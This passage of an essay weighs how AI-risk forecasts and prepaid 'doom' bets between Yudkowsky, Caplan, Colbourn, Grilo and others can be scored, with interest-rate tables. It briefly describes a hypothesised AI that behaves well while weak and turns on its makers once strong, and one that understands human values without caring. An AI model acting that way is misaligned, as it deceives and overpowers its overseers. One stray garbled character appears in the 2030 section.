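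Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be a good source of probabilities. Rohin Shah gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it helps in one in two. Other participants doubted that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was as high as 99.99%, and one guessed 95%, but even at 95% the work would help in only one future in 20. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but Garfinkel's examples, though selected, are a reason to be careful about adopting Yudkowsky's estimate. The dispute between pessimists and moderates is largely about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

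Christiano added his own examples in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong to expect the Higgs boson, and lost. He had also said in many places that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano thought both showed a poor understanding of how science works. Only the Higgs prediction was staked and has a clear result. Nobody can settle the claim about small groups until someone builds real AI.

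Some of Christiano's other criticisms concern predictions that Yudkowsky never made. He thought that if Yudkowsky had made concrete forecasts about how AI training would change over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them. He also suspected that Yudkowsky should have lost credit for doubting that imitating human thought could produce powerful AI. In a 2022 comment on Jotto999's post, he added that AI was taking a long time to get from mediocre to excellent human performance, while Yudkowsky had expected this to happen quickly. Language models' olympiad scores rose rapidly in 2025, so someone scoring this point today might judge Yudkowsky more favorably.

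### Understanding values and pursuing them

Critics have also gone back to what pessimists wrote about alignment itself. In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett argued that people at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they once did. MIRI had stressed in its older writing how hard it is to specify what people value. In a story Yudkowsky published in 2007, someone uses a machine that grants wishes to get their mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing up the building. GPT-4 could easily identify this as an outcome the person didn't want. Barnett thought it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and that developers could use such judgements to train other systems.

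Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had never doubted that a capable AI would understand human values, and had worried instead about what it would pursue. An AI could understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist can with a victim.

They were making this distinction well before GPT-4 came out, so they did not invent it to escape the evidence. In 2013, Bensinger wrote about an AI that knows what people want and does not care. Christiano accepted something similar nine months before GPT-4's release. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that an AI would learn how the world works more robustly than it would learn a habit like "generally being nice".

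Barnett accepted the distinction too. But he claimed that the older writing had also described the problem of expressing human values in a form that developers could inspect and use, and that language models had gone a long way towards solving it. So the two sides ended up arguing about what MIRI had meant by specifying values. It is also unclear how far GPT-4's judgements could be trusted as a target. Christiano doubts there is any reward he would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it could.

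Barnett seems right that some of the old writing made capturing everyday human judgement sound harder than it turned out to be, but MIRI also seems right that its case never depended mainly on this difficulty. If both are right, we should think alignment is slightly easier than we did before. Nobody can say how much easier, because no one at MIRI had published a probability that an AI would be able to capture everyday human judgement before it became dangerous.

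The good behaviour of most current models is even harder to score. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined developers testing an AI that seems safer the smarter it gets, while anyone still worried has to explain a long history of false alarms. He thought such an AI might turn on its makers once it was strong enough. Pessimists can therefore say in good faith that they expected weak systems to behave well. But good behaviour should reassure them at least slightly if misbehaviour would make them more worried.

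### One finding, two readings

The same problem arises with new evidence when nobody has made a forecast, as with METR's 2026 finding that AI models could not yet design useful evaluations.

Pessimists and moderates can both say they expected this. A pessimist can argue that AI will speed up the dangerous work before it helps much with alignment. A moderate can cite Christiano's view that AI will contribute to research in small ways long before it contributes in large ones, and can add that METR's staff could at least tell that the evaluations were no good. The pessimist might answer that useless work is easy to spot, and that the danger comes from work that looks right but is wrong.

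One of Christiano's predictions in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* comes close to a test. He expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also "greatly accelerate the pace of alignment research". METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that this time may be near, though the estimate covered only well-defined tasks. If so, the useless evaluations look like a bad sign for his prediction. But evaluation design is only one part of alignment research, Christiano never said how much acceleration would count as great, and neither he nor Yudkowsky gave a probability.

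In 2022, they could have agreed to predict, for example, whether alignment researchers would rate at least a quarter of AI-designed evaluations as useful as those by their colleagues, without knowing who designed each one. The test would take place when an outside evaluator first found that AI had doubled the pace of research at a leading company. Suppose Christiano had said 70% and Yudkowsky 20%. A "no" would have earned Yudkowsky 1.4 bits, and a "yes" would have earned Christiano 1.8. Either result would have counted for more than the olympiad gold, and on a question much closer to alignment.

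## Betting on catastrophe itself

People cannot bet on human extinction in the ordinary way, where the loser pays once the result is known, because a pessimist who turned out to be right would have nobody to collect from and nothing to spend the money on. The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of a pessimist who agrees to receive $100 after doom and to pay $100 otherwise. The pessimist would never receive the $100, so they can only lose.

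The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money immediately and pays back a larger sum if humanity is still around on an agreed date. This works like a loan. Someone who receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years has borrowed at about 7.2% a year.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017 Caplan announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth then. He said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending for any reason, since he could not collect his winnings if something other than AI ended it.

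Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan therefore saw the wager as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Whether the deal is good for Yudkowsky depends on how likely he thinks doom is, and also on how much he prefers money now to money later. Suppose that, if he were sure the world would survive, he would value $102 next year the same as $100 today. At this 2% rate, $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017. He has to pay only if the world survives, so he breaks even if he gives survival a chance of 100/155, or about 65%, and doom a chance of 35%. For any real interest rate r, the formula is

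break-even chance of doom = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Real interest rate | Value in 2017 of $200 in 2030 | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 1% | $176 | 43% |
| 2% | $155 | 35% |
| 3% | $136 | 27% |
| 4% | $120 | 17% |
| 5% | $106 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $100 | 0% |

At 5.5% interest, Yudkowsky could take the money even if he thought doom was impossible, since many people borrow at higher rates. Accepting the bet therefore doesn't show whether he thinks doom by 2030 is 50% or 5% likely.

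We learn just as little from Caplan's side of the bet. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, he would expect to profit as long as the chance of being repaid was above 65%. A moderate who gave doom by 2030 a 20% chance could therefore have taken the same side and expected to profit.

Yudkowsky also said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, including one that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he was exploiting Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival. But he added that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

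He had accepted an even better loan in 2012. According to a LessWrong registry of bets, another user paid him $100, and he must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if the Earth still exists in roughly its current form in 2112. The interest rate is 0.7% a year after inflation, which would attract almost anyone, whatever they think about AI.

### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made several prepaid bets for larger sums. Vasco Grilo describes one of them in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. Grilo plans to give the money to an animal charity.

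The following year, bruce (2025) reported a similar arrangement in *Legal template for conditional gift deed*. The writer gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion people are alive at the time.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Colbourn had accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky. Caplan would pay $250 immediately and receive $500 plus inflation on 1 January 2030. He noted that he would now double his money in under four years, but added that pessimists should think the bet had become better for their side, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

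| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives | Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017) | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn (2024) | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn (2026) | $250 | $500 | at least 19% | about 46% |

Shorter bets are better evidence of belief because interest has less time to build up. Raising the alternative interest rate from 2% to 5% lowers Colbourn's break-even chance in the bet with Grilo only from 46% to 40%, but it lowers Yudkowsky's from 35% to 6%. Colbourn had told Grilo that artificial general intelligence was up to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. His median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so he expected to lose a little money on average.

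But Colbourn had other reasons to accept. He thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028. He also hoped to more than double his own investments by then if the world survived. Someone who hoped for such returns could take this bet without expecting doom.

### Sceptics on the other side

Caplan and Grilo are sceptics of AI risk, not moderates. Caplan called Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful" in 2017 and was still scoffing at it in 2026. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. If Colbourn loses the bet, a moderate who gave doom by the end of 2027 a 10% chance will have forecast almost as accurately as Grilo.

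Caplan has also been sceptical about what AI can do. He bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029, though losing that bet would not show that he is wrong about extinction. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he reported that GPT-4 had got an A on a test three months after ChatGPT got a D on it.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is about whether AI will change the world economy dramatically. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and Caplan is the judge.

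Karnofsky breaks even if he gives these outcomes a one-in-six chance. Quadrupling output in twenty years takes about 7.2% annual growth, whereas 3% would not double it. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost over every earlier twenty-year period.

Neither man had to pay in advance, because a boom or a partial collapse would leave people able to settle. If either dies before the bet is settled, no money is owed, though a backup judge will still name a winner. The bet counts very good and very bad changes as the same result, and Karnofsky was undecided about which to expect, so a win for him would not show whether alignment had succeeded.

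*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a larger bet, made in August 2026, that covers only the boom. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. They break even if the chance of that is 20%. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession will not count. Like the growth bet that Christiano offered Yudkowsky in 2021, this one cannot pay off for someone who expects the economy to look fairly normal until everyone dies.

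### What survival would show

If humanity is still here in 2028, people who expected doom by then should lose some credibility. Someone who gave doom a 50% chance gave survival only 50%, while Grilo gave it almost 100%. Survival would therefore be about one bit of evidence in Grilo's favor, as much as Yudkowsky got from the olympiad.

Humanity's survival to the bet's deadline would be evidence against short timelines to doom, but hardly any evidence about whether alignment is difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist and a moderate both see a 40% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by 2030. If it does exist, the pessimist sees a 90% chance that it kills everyone, and the moderate sees a 20% chance.

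| What happens by 2030 | Pessimist's probability | Moderate's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No such AI exists | 60% | 60% |
| It exists and humanity survives | 4% | 32% |
| It exists and kills everyone | 36% | 8% |

Someone who learned only that humanity had survived would compare the pessimist's 64% with the moderate's 92% and favor the moderate by about 1.4 to one. But people in 2030 will also know a lot about the AI of the time. Both forecasters gave a 60% chance that it would clearly be unable to overpower anyone, so that outcome would favor neither of them. If it could have overpowered humanity and humanity survived anyway, the result would favor the moderate by eight to one, or three bits. People may not agree on whether it could have, though, because the夠 behavior of a system that never tries to take over does not show whether it could succeed.

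People can settle a bet on human extinction only if humanity survives, so the optimist wins every settled bet, even if survival was very unlikely. A long list of wins for Caplan would therefore be little evidence that the risk was low.

Yudkowsky made a more relevant forecast in a 2016 exchange with Caplan (Econlib, 2016). He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was continuing as usual two years after an AI passed a really demanding Turing test, one covering every human ability that a one-hour conversation can reveal. The forecast does not depend on when such an AI arrives. The two sides would have to agree on who runs the test and how hard the judges try to expose the AI before they could bet on it.

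In one of Yudkowsky's oldest bets, a user called Unknown paid him $10 in 2008, according to the LessWrong registry. Yudkowsky owes $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds a superintelligent AI "without paying any attention to Friendliness", his word at the time for alignment, and the world does not end. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if he gives this a 1% chance of ever happening. Surviving until some date cannot settle the bet, because it depends on someone building a superintelligence. The leading AI companies now employ people to work on alignment, so even if one of them built a harmless superintelligence, Yudkowsky could argue that it had not met the condition.

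### Collateral, default and publicity

The optimist in a prepaid bet wants a guarantee of repayment, but the pessimist wants to spend the money. Colbourn would have to lock up money until 2028 to guarantee the €20,000 he may owe. Commenters on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one of them citing Yudkowsky, objected that this defeats the purpose of the bet. If he has €20,000 to lock up, he could give €10,000 of it to PauseAI without betting.

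Colbourn replied that he was keeping about half his money for the long term anyway, because he thought there was roughly a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. This made collateral less of a burden, but spending his savings would still have been cheaper than betting unless they doubled by 2028. He hoped they would, so he was partly betting on his investments.

A house might be better collateral, because the owner can keep using it until the deadline. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 on those terms. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a court would probably not enforce the contract. The template bruce published is meant to reduce this problem by structuring the deal as a conditional gift, though bruce does not claim that this guarantees enforcement.

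If the debt is unsecured, the optimist is also betting on the pessimist's honesty and finances. One commenter under Caplan's 2017 post thought the main uncertainty was whether both men, or their estates, would remember and bother to settle. A commenter under Grilo's post warned that a pessimist who still expects doom when the debt is due might think the money better spent on preventing it. Colbourn said he would not do this, because he blamed that kind of short-term thinking for the danger from AI.

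Grilo assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, so the bet was worthwhile for him if he expected to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn owed. He expected 90%. His willingness to bet therefore shows that he thought the combined chance of doom or default was reasonably low, but the odds don't imply his stated figure of one in ten million.

Caplan argued that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. His argument is too strong, because someone who gives doom a 50% chance also sees a 50% chance of having to live with the debts. Lenders also have to be willing. Colbourn said he could not get bank loans because he had no stable income, though he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 by January 2028. The bet would cost him nearly €6,000 more than the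 loan, plus inflation.

Colbourn made the bet mainly for publicity. He said his major motivation was to show how serious he was, and that he would have preferred to bet against someone hostile to his concerns. One commenter credited him for being open about this, but thought it slightly bad for people to present a bet as a statement of belief when they expect to lose money and make up for it in attention. A public bet does put his reputation at risk, but the probabilities he stated in the discussion are better evidence of his beliefs than the terms he accepted.

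### Changing the stake or the question

In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (kokotajlod, 2020) proposed giving cash now to someone who had longer AI timelines than his. In return, if that person later moved a long way towards his view, they would have to admit publicly that he had been right and give him a platform. This could be useful to him before any catastrophe, when money might not be. But the other person decides whether they have changed their mind, and the admission would be about timelines, not catastrophe.

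Another proposal is for pessimists to bet on the adoption of policies that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. If the policy is adopted, the pessimist wins money and is more likely to live long enough to spend it. If it isn't, they lose money they expected to have less use for.

This makes the payment worthwhile, but it also distorts the odds. Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 20% chance, and puts the chance of survival at 80% with it and 20% without it. If they bet on the moratorium and care about money only in futures where they survive, a win matters to them in 16% of futures (0.2 × 0.8), and so does a loss (0.8 × 0.2). They should accept even odds on an event they consider 20% likely. An observer might conclude that they were optimistic about the moratorium.

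The calculation is harder for pessimists who want to spend their winnings on reducing the risk. Money may be most useful to them if the policy narrowly fails and there is still time to try again, so they might prefer to bet against it. Betting for the policy also ties up money they could spend campaigning for it, and gives whoever takes the other side a reason to oppose it. The result would mostly be evidence about politics, since governments could pass a moratorium because they wrongly believed that alignment was hard, or reject one even if it was.
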